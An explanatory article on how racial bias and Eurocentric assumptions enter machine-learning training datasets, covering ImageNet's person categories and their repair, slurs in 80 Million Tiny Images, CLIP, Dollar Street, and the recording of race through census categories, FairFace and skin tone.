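# Racial bias and Eurocentric assumptions in machine-learning training datasets

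## Training datasets, race and Eurocentrism

A training dataset is the collection of examples (images, texts or pairs of the two) from which a machine-learning model learns. The people who build it decide which things to name, which websites to copy and which pictures are good enough to keep. Racial bias enters when these decisions leave out a racial group or tie it to demeaning words and roles. Eurocentrism is the broader fault of treating European and North American people, concepts and standards as the universal norm and others as deviations from it. The largest public datasets now hold billions of items, too many to inspect by hand, so most people who train a model on one rely on decisions they have never seen.

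### How people make a dataset

A hypothetical small company that wants software to recognise wedding photographs and sort them into albums would typically follow five steps.

The team begins by choosing categories: bride, groom, cake, bouquet, church, first dance. The list has no word for the mandap, the canopy under which a Hindu couple marries, or for the tea that a Chinese couple serves to their parents, so pictures of them will be filed under the nearest available word or under "other". The team then runs an image search for the English word "wedding" and copies the first 200,000 results with their captions, which favours pages in English and pages that are already popular.

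The next step is filtering, in which a rule or a model automatically discards material it scores as low quality, unsafe or irrelevant. The team drops small files, captions in other languages, and any picture that an existing model rates as unlikely to show a wedding. If that model was trained mostly on white dresses, a picture of a bride in red scores lower and may be discarded. In the fourth step, the team hires annotators to label the examples and keeps whatever label two out of three of them choose. Annotators in Ohio may well label the bride in the red lehenga as a guest, which annotators in Jaipur would not do. The last step is release, when the team publishes the files with a short description and strangers train models on them for purposes the team never considered.

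Because the search comes before annotation, even careful annotators cannot label a photograph that the search missed, and readers cannot tell from a count of the published files what the filter removed.

### How models learn from the examples

During training, an image classifier outputs a probability for every category on a fixed list for each photograph. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the annotators' label and adjusts the model's parameters to make that label slightly more probable. After enough repetitions, the classifier reproduces the annotators' judgements, including any mistakes they made consistently.

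An image generator learns from pictures with captions. In the most common design, the training procedure adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it, using the caption as a guide. A user later supplies only a caption, and the model starts from pure noise. The image it produces for "bride" depends on which training pictures had that word in their captions. A language model's basic training uses only text and requires no annotators. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the one that actually followed. If most of the text about weddings mentions churches and white dresses, the model learns to predict those as likely continuations.

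CLIP needs a longer explanation, because dataset builders use it to filter images and developers use it to guide image generators, as well as to classify. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it at the company OpenAI from 400 million image-caption pairs. They trained two networks together, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Both kinds of arrow lie in the same space, so a photograph and a sentence become directly comparable. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

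$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. Matching each image in a batch with every caption gives slightly more than a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are genuine. Training raised the cosine similarity of the genuine pairs and lowered that of all the others.

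CLIP can sort pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to recognise. The user supplies the categories when using the model and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text network turns each sentence into a vector, and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between each of these vectors and the photograph's. A softmax function then converts the scaled similarities into a probability for each category. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, CLIP picked the right category 76.2% of the time. That equals the score of ResNet-50, an older model trained on ImageNet's own 1.28 million labelled examples, none of which CLIP had used.

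CLIP is trained without a fixed list of categories, but someone still has to write one before it can classify images. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, some category on the list always gets the highest probability, even when none fits. The scaling also turns small differences in similarity into confident answers. Radford and colleagues capped the scaling factor at 100. At that setting, if "festival" and "wedding" were the only categories, a photograph of a Yoruba wedding with similarities of 0.28 to "festival" and 0.25 to "wedding" (invented figures) would get a 95% probability of being a festival.

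The training data was also built from a list. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, the team searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each query. The core of the list was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. English Wikipedia has extensive material about India and Nigeria, so this choice does not prove that the collection was narrow. But a custom without a common English name was unlikely to have its own query, and the cap balanced the data across search terms rather than across peoples or places.

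### Race as a social category

People sort one another into races by appearance, ancestry and history, and the categories they use depend on where and when they live. Someone whom Americans call Black may be called *pardo* (brown or mixed) in Brazil. The 1930 United States census was the only one to count "Mexican" as a race. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) draws on the sociology of race to argue that computer scientists wrongly treat race as a fixed attribute of a person, like height. It also argues that race has real effects even though it is socially constructed. Dropping race from the data would therefore leave racial inequality in place and make it harder to measure.

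Hanna and colleagues use COMPAS, a program that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend, to show how unreliable records of race can be. Journalists at ProPublica compared its scores for Black and white defendants, which led to the best-known dispute in the field. The racial labels came from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, which recorded Hispanic as a race, whereas the US census treats it as an ethnicity. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told them that a person's race can change from record to record within one jurisdiction.

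Race also differs from skin tone, ethnicity and nationality, which people often use in its place. Skin tone is a physical property that an instrument can measure, ethnicity rests on a shared culture, language or descent, and nationality is legal membership of a state. An engineer from Chennai and an engineer from Lagos may have the same skin tone, yet an American form will put one under Asian and the other under Black, and both may hold British passports. In *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial face-analysis software, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru grouped faces by skin tone because they considered racial labels too unstable. Skin-tone groups are easier to reproduce, but comparing them cannot reveal a fault that affects, for example, East Asian faces of every shade.

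Most large image collections do not record people's race, so researchers estimate it from faces. These estimates measure perceived race or ethnicity, the category that an observer or a classifier assigns from appearance, which may differ from the one the person would report.

### Eurocentrism and the decolonial critique

The economist Samir Amin developed the idea of Eurocentrism in his writing on global capitalism and the gap between its rich core and poorer periphery. INFLIBNET's *Eurocentrism*, an Indian university text, summarizes his argument that Eurocentric thinking contradicts itself. It denies anything universal by assuming that each people has a fixed culture which determines its own historical path, yet it presents itself as universal by treating the imitation of Europeans as everyone's destiny. The invented wedding list does something similar on a small scale by using one region's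 customs as the general description of a wedding.

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the term "coloniality of power" for the colonial hierarchies that outlived colonial rule. He located them in four areas: authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Datasets belong mainly to the area of knowledge, because their categories reflect assumptions about what there is to know.

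Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, applied this thinking to artificial intelligence. They described five areas in which present-day practice continues a colonial one: automated decision systems, the low-paid labelling of data, the testing of unfinished systems on foreign populations, the writing of national AI policies, and AI projects for international development. Labelling bears most directly on datasets. Many annotators work in former colonies for very low pay and with little legal protection, while the companies that profit are elsewhere. In one case of testing abroad, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tried out its tools on elections in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. *Decolonial AI* proposes that engineers question their own assumptions as part of technical work, that the powerful learn from the people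 they usually instruct, and that affected communities take part in design.

This is an interpretation of history, and Mohamed and colleagues made no measurements. A sceptic could answer that labelling firms go where wages are low and many people speak English. Mohamed and colleagues would reply that colonial history helps to explain both. They also grant that labelling work provides income and flexibility, and warn that their approach can be reduced to crude oppositions such as "West and the rest".

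The main objection to the word Eurocentrism is that it can conflate being European, American, English-speaking and rich, each of which would affect a dataset differently. If the cause is wealth, a model should do badly on images of kitchens in poor Romanian households and well on those in rich Seoul households. If it is language, Germany should appear less often than its wealth would suggest, and Jamaica more often. If it is the United States, France should be nearly as underrepresented as Thailand. A link with wealth would be consistent with Amin's theory, which ties Eurocentrism to the world economy from the start. The distinction still matters for repairing a dataset, because translating the search terms will do little to add poor households whose photographs are not online.

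### The Shirley cards

Colour photography had a similar problem decades before anyone scraped the web for training data. From the 1940s Kodak supplied photo laboratories with a reference picture that technicians called a Shirley card. It showed a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothing beside colour scales, and it often bore the word "NORMAL", as the media scholar Lorna Roth recounts in Revista ZUM's *A Matter of Skin* (2016). 99% Invisible's *Shirley Cards* describes how laboratories used it. Kodak sent the finished card together with the negative. Technicians printed the negative on their own machine, compared the print with the card and adjusted the colours until they matched. They then used the same settings for customers' film, whatever the customers' skin colour.

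Roth (2009), in *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm*, attributes the poor rendering of darker skin to a similar bias toward light skin in film emulsion and, later, in the design of digital cameras. Dark faces came out muddy or so black that only the eyes and teeth showed detail. The problem was most obvious in group pictures. When Kodak photographed school graduations in Rochester, New York, in the 1950s, the features of darker-skinned children were lost and lighter-skinned children were overexposed. The same children looked much better when photographed one at a time, because the photographer could compensate.

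Roth told KALW (2014), a Californian radio station, that the original choice was commercial, because most people who bought cameras in the 1950s were white and the makers saw no need for a wider range. Later events fit that account. Parents complained, but Kodak executives told Roth that the push to improve the browns came in the 1960s and 1970s from a chocolate company and from furniture makers, whose advertisements could not show the difference between dark and milk chocolate or between one wood and another. In the early 1980s Kodak brought out a portrait film for wedding photographers, who needed to capture white gowns and black tuxedos in one frame. It did not produce reference cards with African, Asian and white women until 1996 and 1997, and the women were all rather pale. The evidence about motives comes from interviews, some of them conducted decades after the events. The engineers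 Roth met had long insisted that their decisions were purely technical, and they may have believed it, since a card marked "normal" gave them no reason to think otherwise.

### Kinds of bias and kinds of harm

Representation bias means that a group's share of a dataset differs from its share of a reference population, so a claim of representation bias is incomplete unless it names that population. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) ran face-analysis software on 79,902 faces from LAION-5B, a public collection of image-caption pairs taken from the web, and estimated that 50 to 60% were White. That is more than three times the share in their reference, an equal split of about 16% for each racial group. There would be almost no excess relative to the US population, which is a little under 60% non-Hispanic white.

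A stereotypical association is a different fault, in which a group appears together with a word, role or trait more often than the group's overall share predicts. Suppose that one in five people in the wedding dataset is South Asian and one in twenty has the label "waiter". If the two were unrelated, South Asian waiters would make up 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, of the people shown. If they actually make up 3%, there are three times as many as expected. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues divide this excess by the largest excess possible, so that 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest. Here the result is (0.03 − 0.01) / (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.5. In LAION-5B, they found a value of 0.42 for men with angry expressions. Associations between race and expression were weak and depended on which software estimated race. Adding more South Asian people to the wedding pictures would correct their overall share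 but leave the association intact if the new pictures also showed waiters.

Representational harm demeans, stereotypes or erases a group, and it can arise from accurate data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of the 500 largest American companies, so search results that matched this figure would show almost only men and reinforce the stereotype. They argue that the people affected and others with a stake in the results should judge whether to match the figure, and that the question cannot be settled from the data.

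Allocative harm withholds a resource, an opportunity or liberty. Mohamed and colleagues cite a program, examined by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find the sickest patients and measured need by the cost of each patient's care. American hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were and selected them less often. A larger sample of Black patients would not have fixed this, because the error came from using cost as the label for need.

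## Choosing the categories that people and objects are sorted into

The builders of a labelled dataset must choose its categories before collecting anything, and borrowing a list is easier than writing one. ImageNet, the photograph collection on which OpenAI tested CLIP, took its list from WordNet, an English lexical database that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, so "dogsled", "dog sled" and "dog sleigh" count as one concept with one definition. It also arranges the sets in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a working dog, a working dog is a dog, and so on up to animal.

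About 80,000 of the sets are nouns, and Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, planned to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. They assumed that English nouns are a neutral inventory of the world. This is reasonable for animals, and ImageNet soon had 147 categories of dog. It is much less reasonable for people, because English nouns include insults and racial labels, or for household goods, which differ from place to place. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How That Weird Face App Everyone Is Using Works* traces the vocabulary to a standard corpus of edited English, to which WordNet's compilers added words from various published works.

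### From nouns to labelled photographs

Deng and colleagues searched for each set's synonyms on several image search engines, which their poster, ImageNet (2009), lists as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each query returned at most about a thousand results, so the team added more queries. If a noun's definition contained the name of its parent category, they also searched for the noun with that name added, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Translation could bring in pictures from other countries but could not add categories for things without an English name.

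Only about one in ten search results was correct, so people had to check the candidate pictures, which averaged more than 10,000 per category. The team hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a noun, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and selected the pictures that showed what the noun described.

Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. The team first collected at least ten votes on each picture in a sample and used them to calculate how reliable each pattern of votes was. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million candidate pictures, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang,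 Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a later review whose team included two of ImageNet's original builders.

A separate group of people checked 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. That figure measures only whether a picture matches its noun. Nobody asked the checkers whether a noun was fit to apply to a person, so a category called "loser" could score just as high if they agreed on what a loser looks like.

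### The person categories and ImageNet Roulette

The finished ImageNet collection had about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories, 2,832 of which were for kinds of people. *Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, described these categories. They included races and nationalities (Black, White, Zulu, Mexican-American), jobs and hobbies, but also "Failure", "Hypocrite", "Bad Person" and many slurs. A child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". A photograph of a dark-skinned toddler in tattered clothes, holding a sooty doll, was labelled "toy".

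Crawford and Paglen argue that nouns range from concrete to abstract and from descriptive to judgemental, and that ImageNet's builders ignored these differences. The builders wanted pictures for every noun, so the search engines and the workers had to find faces for "hypocrite" just as they found fruit for "apple". Crawford and Paglen compare this with physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from the face.

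To show what a model would learn from such data, Crawford and Paglen trained a classifier on the person categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. The site detected faces in photographs that visitors uploaded and gave each face a label from the list. The tool went viral in September 2019. BuzzFeed News found that a white reporter and his white editor received labels unrelated to race, while many people of colour received only an ethnic label, and sometimes a racist one. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, quotes a user whose pictures were all labelled "Black", "Black African", "Negroid" or "Negro", though the list also included "doctor" and "parent". Smithsonian Magazine's *Art Project Shows Racial Biases in Artificial Intelligence System* reports that the tool labelled Tabong Kima, a young African-American man, "wrongdoer, offender".

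People chose which of these results to post, and nobody ran the classifier on comparable photographs of Black and white people, so the size of any difference is unknown. A difference would not be surprising, because English-language web pages probably mention a person's race more often when the person is not white. If so, a search for racial terms would collect mostly faces of people who are not white.

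ImageNet's creators replied on 17 September, while the tool was circulating. Yang and colleagues said they had begun reviewing the person categories in September 2018 and had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. They added that researchers mostly used a subset of 1,000 categories from an annual competition. The subset's pictures come largely from Europe and the United States, and its only person categories are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Paglen welcomed the review but said in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019) that for ten years the builders "seem to have had no idea what's in" their datasets.

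The dates support the creators' claim that they had started before the publicity, but their point about use is weaker because developers often train a model on the full collection before adapting it to another task. Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined 65 such models in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* and found that only one had been trained on the repaired version. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that about 15% of the images in ImageNet's non-person categories also have someone in the frame, which could teach a model to associate Black people with "basketball".

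### The repair

Yang and colleagues filtered the person categories twice, first for nouns that might offend and then for nouns that are hard to picture.

| Stage | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Original person categories | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Removed as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Left after the first filter | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Removed as hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

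In 2009 the builders had removed only the nouns that WordNet's own definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or slurs, and many had slipped through. This time twelve graduate students from one department read every noun and its definition, with instructions to reject anything doubtful. Ruiz reports that 438 categories were offensive in any context and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could hurt if misapplied. The students were told to treat race, nationality, religion and sexual orientation as sensitive, so they rejected "Anglo-Saxon" and "Zen Buddhist" along with the slurs. They judged only words, not photographs, and Yang and colleagues stress that "safe" meant the label was inoffensive, not that anyone could or should infer it from a picture.

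For the second filter, Mechanical Turk workers rated each remaining noun's "imageability", or how easily they could form a mental image of it, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only nouns that averaged 4 or more. This threshold kept "rock star" (4.86) and "cashier" (4.20) but removed "job candidate" (2.64) and "hobbyist" (1.20). The median rating was 2.60, so ImageNet had included pictures for hundreds of roles that people struggle to imagine.

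The repair also removed the category "Bahamian". Most of its pictures showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Yang and colleagues explain that such illustrations arise because search engines return the most visually distinctive images for a query, and annotators then agree only on the most distinctive of those. A photograph of a Bahamian accountant at her desk may never come up in the search, and if it does, an annotator has no way to confirm her nationality.

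A hypothetical example shows how much requiring workers to agree on labels can strengthen a stereotype. Suppose that 100 candidate pictures all show Bahamians, ten in costume and 90 in everyday clothes. Each worker votes independently, accepting 90% of the costume pictures and 20% of the others. If two out of three workers must agree, about ten costume pictures and nine others are accepted, so the share of costume pictures rises from 10% to about half. If all three must agree, it rises to 91%, even though every label is correct. ImageNet required more agreement for difficult categories, so its safeguard against wrong labels probably strengthened the stereotype.

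Imageability is an imperfect remedy, because a role can be easy to imagine but impossible to recognise in a photograph. Workers gave "daughter" a perfect 5.0, though nothing in a photograph marks a woman as one. Yang and colleagues suggest that the raters were thinking of their own families. Scores also depended on how familiar the word was. "Cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. "Griot", a West African who recites histories and sings praises for a living, would probably score no higher than "cotter" among raters who did not know the word. "Bridegroom" also received a 5.0, but Yang and colleagues describe the imagery behind that score as highly culturally biased, so a high score may mean only that the raters share a stereotype.

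They also trained a classifier on 143 of the inoffensive categories, using 700 pictures of each, to see whether imageable roles were easier to learn. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories that scored 4 or more for imageability and 53.0% for the rest. The correlation between imageability and accuracy was only 0.23, so imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Raters gave "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, a score of just 2.5, yet the classifier got it right 89% of the time because many of the pictures showed ancient artefacts. A developer therefore cannot conclude from high accuracy that the model has found something visible in the people.

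### Skin colour and rebalancing

Of the 158 categories, 139 had at least 100 images. For each of these, Mechanical Turk workers recorded the apparent gender, age and skin colour (light, medium or dark) of the people in 100 pictures. On average, only 6.2% of the people in a category were labelled as having dark skin. Yang and colleagues did not say what population this figure should be compared with, but sub-Saharan Africa alone has about 15% of the world's people. The share was far higher for "rapper" (66.4%), "basketball player" (34.5%) and "first lady" (51.9%), where most pictures showed Michelle Obama.

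They proposed a web tool that would remove pictures from the larger groups until a category matched a target the user chose, such as equal shares. They chose not to publish the labels for individual pictures, since a wrong guess about someone's gender or skin colour could distress that person. To stop users from working out the labels, the tool would also withhold a tenth of the smallest group and refuse requests where any group had fewer than ten pictures.

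Balancing a category this way discards much of its data. In a category of 1,000 single-person pictures, 62 of them in the dark group, the tool would keep 55 from each of the three groups and drop the other 835. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that withholding the labels also prevents other researchers from measuring a model's error rate for each group.

### What remained after the repair

The repaired ImageNet came out in 2021 with about 1.04 million fewer images. Luccioni and Crawford searched it for pictures from the removed categories and found 25,593 of them, from 1,424 categories. The repair had deleted labels and the images filed under them, but some images had a second label and stayed in the dataset under that one. Pictures from "songstress" remained under "singer", which is harmless, but pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string" and pictures from "lover" under "bosom".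 The remaining pictures equal about 2.5% of the number removed, so the repair mostly worked.

Luccioni and Crawford object more to the categories that the repair deliberately kept. "Rapper" contained only Black men, "legal representative" only men in business suits, and "president" only presidents of the United States. The finding about rappers seems to conflict with the 66.4% in the earlier annotation, although on either account the category links one racial group to one role. Both can be right, because many Black men have medium skin and lighting changes how skin looks in a photograph, but Luccioni and Crawford do not explain how they judged race.

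### Slurs in 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University published another WordNet dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, in 2008. They searched the web for images of about 75,000 nouns and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. They did not have people check the labels, and Deng and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 25% of the images in a category were labeled correctly.

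Prabhu and Birhane found racial slurs among the categories of the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset (*Large Datasets*, 2020). Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the N-word, including pictures of Black people and of monkeys, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. The creators apologised, withdrew the dataset and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they attributed the slurs to automated collection from WordNet's nouns and said the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of all offensive ones. Deleting the offensive categories would have been easy but could have left offensive pictures under other labels, as happened in ImageNet.

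Prabhu and Birhane call the inheritance of such categories the "WordNet effect". They found that a dataset from the Chinese company Tencent still contained at least 315 of the 1,593 categories that ImageNet's team had flagged, including "bad person" and "orphan". The slurs are the clearest evidence that a list of English nouns is not neutral. A dictionary includes a slur so that readers can look up its meaning, but that reason does not apply when the same words are used to label photographs of strangers.

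### Automated essentialism

Luccioni and Crawford argue that the underlying problem is automated essentialism, which better filtering would not solve. They use the term for the assumption that a person's identity is a fixed essence that a machine can read from appearance. Many nouns for people describe a relationship, a history or how someone understands themselves, none of which a photograph records. Annotators who must choose a label anyway rely on expectation, so they label a woman holding a child a "mother" and someone hanging up laundry a "washerwoman". A model trained on these labels then applies the same expectations to new people. The simplest example is "stranger", one of the 158 categories that survived, because the same person can be a stranger to one viewer and a friend to another. Luccioni and Crawford also consider it wrong to label people's identities from images without their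 consent, which the people pictured never gave.

Some roles are visible, however, and recognising them can protect people. Yang and colleagues cite identifying swimmers for safety monitoring, and a driverless car has to recognise a police officer directing traffic. A critic of essentialism could accept both uses but change the labels to "person swimming" and "person in police uniform". These describe what the camera recorded, and the second remains true even if the person is an actor. Yang and colleagues similarly ask whether "basketball player" should become a person interacting with a basketball.

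Changing the wording keeps most of the useful categories and limits the argument to labels that go beyond what a person is visibly doing or wearing. But the pictures stay the same, so if every "person rapping" is a Black man, a model learns the same association as before. To discover that association, someone must also record apparent race or skin colour, which the argument, taken strictly, rules out. Luccioni and Crawford prefer to ask people about themselves, and praise the Casual Conversations dataset, whose paid participants stated their own age and gender. Asking does not work for millions of pictures copied from the web.

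Crawford and Paglen argue more broadly that no neutral standpoint for training data exists, and that deleting offensive terms is therefore no easy fix. The first point is hard to dispute. But even if no list of categories is neutral, some lists require annotators to assume more than others do. An annotator who labels someone a scuba diver assumes far less than one who labels a child a loser.

### Household objects and the Culture Affordance Atlas

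A list of object names can leave out some of the objects people use. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Culture Affordance Atlas* using Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs of everyday objects and activities in homes in 63 countries, with each household's income. Dollar Street files clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator". Nwatu and colleagues propose grouping objects by function instead, because people everywhere sleep, cook and clean but use different things to do it. Sleeping, for example, covers a Western bed, a Nepali charpai and a Malawian straw mat. One object can also have several functions. For example, a household in Togo used charcoal for cooking, and one in Malawi used it for cleaning teeth.

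The team built the atlas largely with AI models. A language model wrote a short description of the function behind each of 270 Dollar Street topics. An image model then captioned every photograph, and a language model picked out the object in the caption that served the function. The team rewrote 1,458 object names by hand. Separately, 21 people in seven countries checked function descriptions and accepted 90% of them. The finished atlas pairs 288 objects with 46 functions in 367 combinations, each with at least one published source, usually ethnographic.

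On average, 38.25% of the images in a topic showed an object that did not match the topic's name. A language model made that comparison, and it may have counted a straw mat in the "bed" topic as a mismatch even though the household sleeps on it.

Nwatu and colleagues then looked for the atlas's 100 rarest objects, such as the calabash and the earthen pot, in the category lists of seven image datasets. ImageNet's 1,000-category subset had 8 of them, COCO's 80 categories had 2, and Open Images, with nearly 20,000 categories, had 61. Thirty-four of the objects appeared in none of the seven lists under a recognisable name. Short lists explain part of this, since a list of 80 categories will miss most rare objects wherever they come from. Without a comparison group of equally rare objects from rich households, the test cannot separate the effect of cultural bias from that of list length. English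 has the word "calabash", so at least some of the omissions come from the builders' choice of nouns rather than gaps in the language.

In a second experiment, Nwatu and colleagues used CLIP to find Dollar Street images, first by topic name and then by function. For each topic, they retrieved as many images as there were correct matches and counted how many were correct. CLIP did better on images from richer homes, but searching by function narrowed that gap by a median of 6 percentage points. With SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, the gap narrowed by 11 points.

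Searching by function description also returned fewer correct images overall. CLIP tends to match single nouns rather than whole sentences, so a request for an object that cleans dishes returned images of dishes. A further test is more persuasive, because a gap can narrow simply when results get worse for the better-served group. When the team combined name and function, as in "a dishwasher that cleans dishes and utensils", results improved markedly for poorer homes and fell only slightly for richer ones.

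A list of functions is not neutral either. The language model derived these functions from Dollar Street's English topics, so a custom without a topic got no function. But categories based on function can include more things that the list's author has never seen. In the invented wedding dataset, a category for "the place where the couple marries" would include both the church and the mandap. The dataset would still miss the Chinese tea ceremony unless someone on the team knew to add it.

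## Deciding how race is recorded

To check whether every picture labelled "rapper" shows a Black man, someone has to record race, and the result depends on what they record. Hanna and colleagues adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of what a column headed "race" can contain. The column may hold the identity people give in their own words, the box they tick on a form, the race that strangers assign to them, the race they believe strangers assign to them, or physical features such as skin colour. These can differ for the same person, and each suits a different question. The box on a form suits population statistics, but a study of racial profiling by shop guards needs the race that the guards see. Dataset builders who copy photographs from the web usually have only an observer's guess, even when their question calls for a different kind of record.

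### Census categories, self-reports and countries

Many dataset builders start from the US census categories. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets federal statistical standards, told agencies to use five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. Schools and large companies adopted them too. A revision in 1997 made Hispanic an ethnicity, gave Pacific Islanders their own group and let people choose more than one race. A 2024 revision added a Middle Eastern or North African category.

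Census categories let a dataset builder compare a dataset with official population figures. They also track American inequality well. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five ways of measuring race, in which a five-group version of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health. The groups can also be subdivided, which is useful because an analyst can merge narrow groups later but cannot split a broad one. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) lists all the categories used in US mortgage records, which include "Asian" and seven narrower answers, such as Filipino and Korean.

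Any list of races leaves some people out. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (2025) reports that a choice between Black and White would have excluded 11% of Americans in 2023. It suggests that counting multiracial people in each of their groups can be informative, although the shares then add up to more than 100%. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, compared races inferred mostly from names with a survey that allowed several answers. For all but two of the 55 respondents who gave more than one race, the inferred race matched one of their answers, which is a lenient test. Many of the Middle Eastern respondents whom the method wrongly classed as White had names that the software labeled Jewish, which the researchers had decided to count as White.

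Self-reports are the best evidence of identity, but they can change. American surveys suggest that people may describe themselves as lighter when their income rises, and as darker when they lose a job or go to prison. Collecting self-reports also requires people's cooperation or public records. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), a Brazilian face-recognition benchmark, uses public material about politicians, including the race or colour they declared. Brazil's census offers five answers, which are *branca* (white), *preta* (black), *parda* (brown or mixed), *amarela* (of East Asian descent) and *indígena* (Indigenous). American forms have no equivalent of *parda*. The benchmark's creators share it only with academics, on request, because they don't have the right to publish every image.

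Recording country of origin avoids racial judgements and shows which parts of the world a dataset covers. But a photograph's location tag records where it was taken, which may not be where the person pictured comes from, and a country can contain many ethnic groups. For example, a count by country would not show whether a dataset's images of Brazilians include Black Brazilians.

Dataset builders who apply US census groups worldwide assume that American racial categories fit everyone. This assumption is easy to overlook because the categories come with existing datasets and software. In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue and colleagues (2025) tested an auditing method on 10,000 computer-generated faces from a commercial collection. The collection's makers used categories from the 2000 US census, generating almost equal numbers of Caucasian, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, and Black faces, although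 the people shown do not exist and have no nationality.

### FairFace's seven groups

The best-known adaptation of the census list is FairFace, a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) treated Latino as a race identifiable from a face, separated Middle Eastern faces from White ones, and divided Asians into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples of either.

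Three Mechanical Turk workers labeled each face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo kept any label that at least two of them chose. They then trained a model on these labels and rechecked by hand the faces for which the model's label differed. This removes careless errors but would leave any mistake that the workers and the model both made.

Other researchers use the resulting classifier to estimate the racial make-up of datasets without racial labels. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested it on tweeted pictures from four countries, news photographs and pictures of protests, again using workers' judgements as the correct answers. The table shows its average accuracy over the three collections.

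| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

On the protest pictures, it recognised only 16.9% of Latino faces, barely better than the 14% expected from random guessing among seven groups. Later papers often quote higher figures. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues, for example, cite 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for non-White faces, but those figures come from a test on FairFace's own pictures that used only four broad groups.

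An auditor who relies on this classifier will therefore assign about three in four Latino faces to another group. The Latino total could still be roughly right if the classifier mislabeled enough other faces as Latino, but then most faces labeled Latino would belong to other groups. When Dominguez-Catena and colleagues ran FairFace and DeepFace on the same faces from LAION-5B, FairFace labeled more of them Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did. Both programs labeled most of the faces White, and the Black, Indian and Latino shares were each smaller than they would be if all groups were equal in size. The White majority is therefore a more reliable finding than the exact share of any smaller group.

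### Measuring skin tone

Dataset builders who record skin tone instead of race do not have to decide who is Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo rejected this approach because lighting changes how skin looks, one person's skin varies over time, and lightness does not distinguish East Asian from White faces. Other researchers prefer it because skin colour affects how a camera records a face, whatever the person's ancestry.

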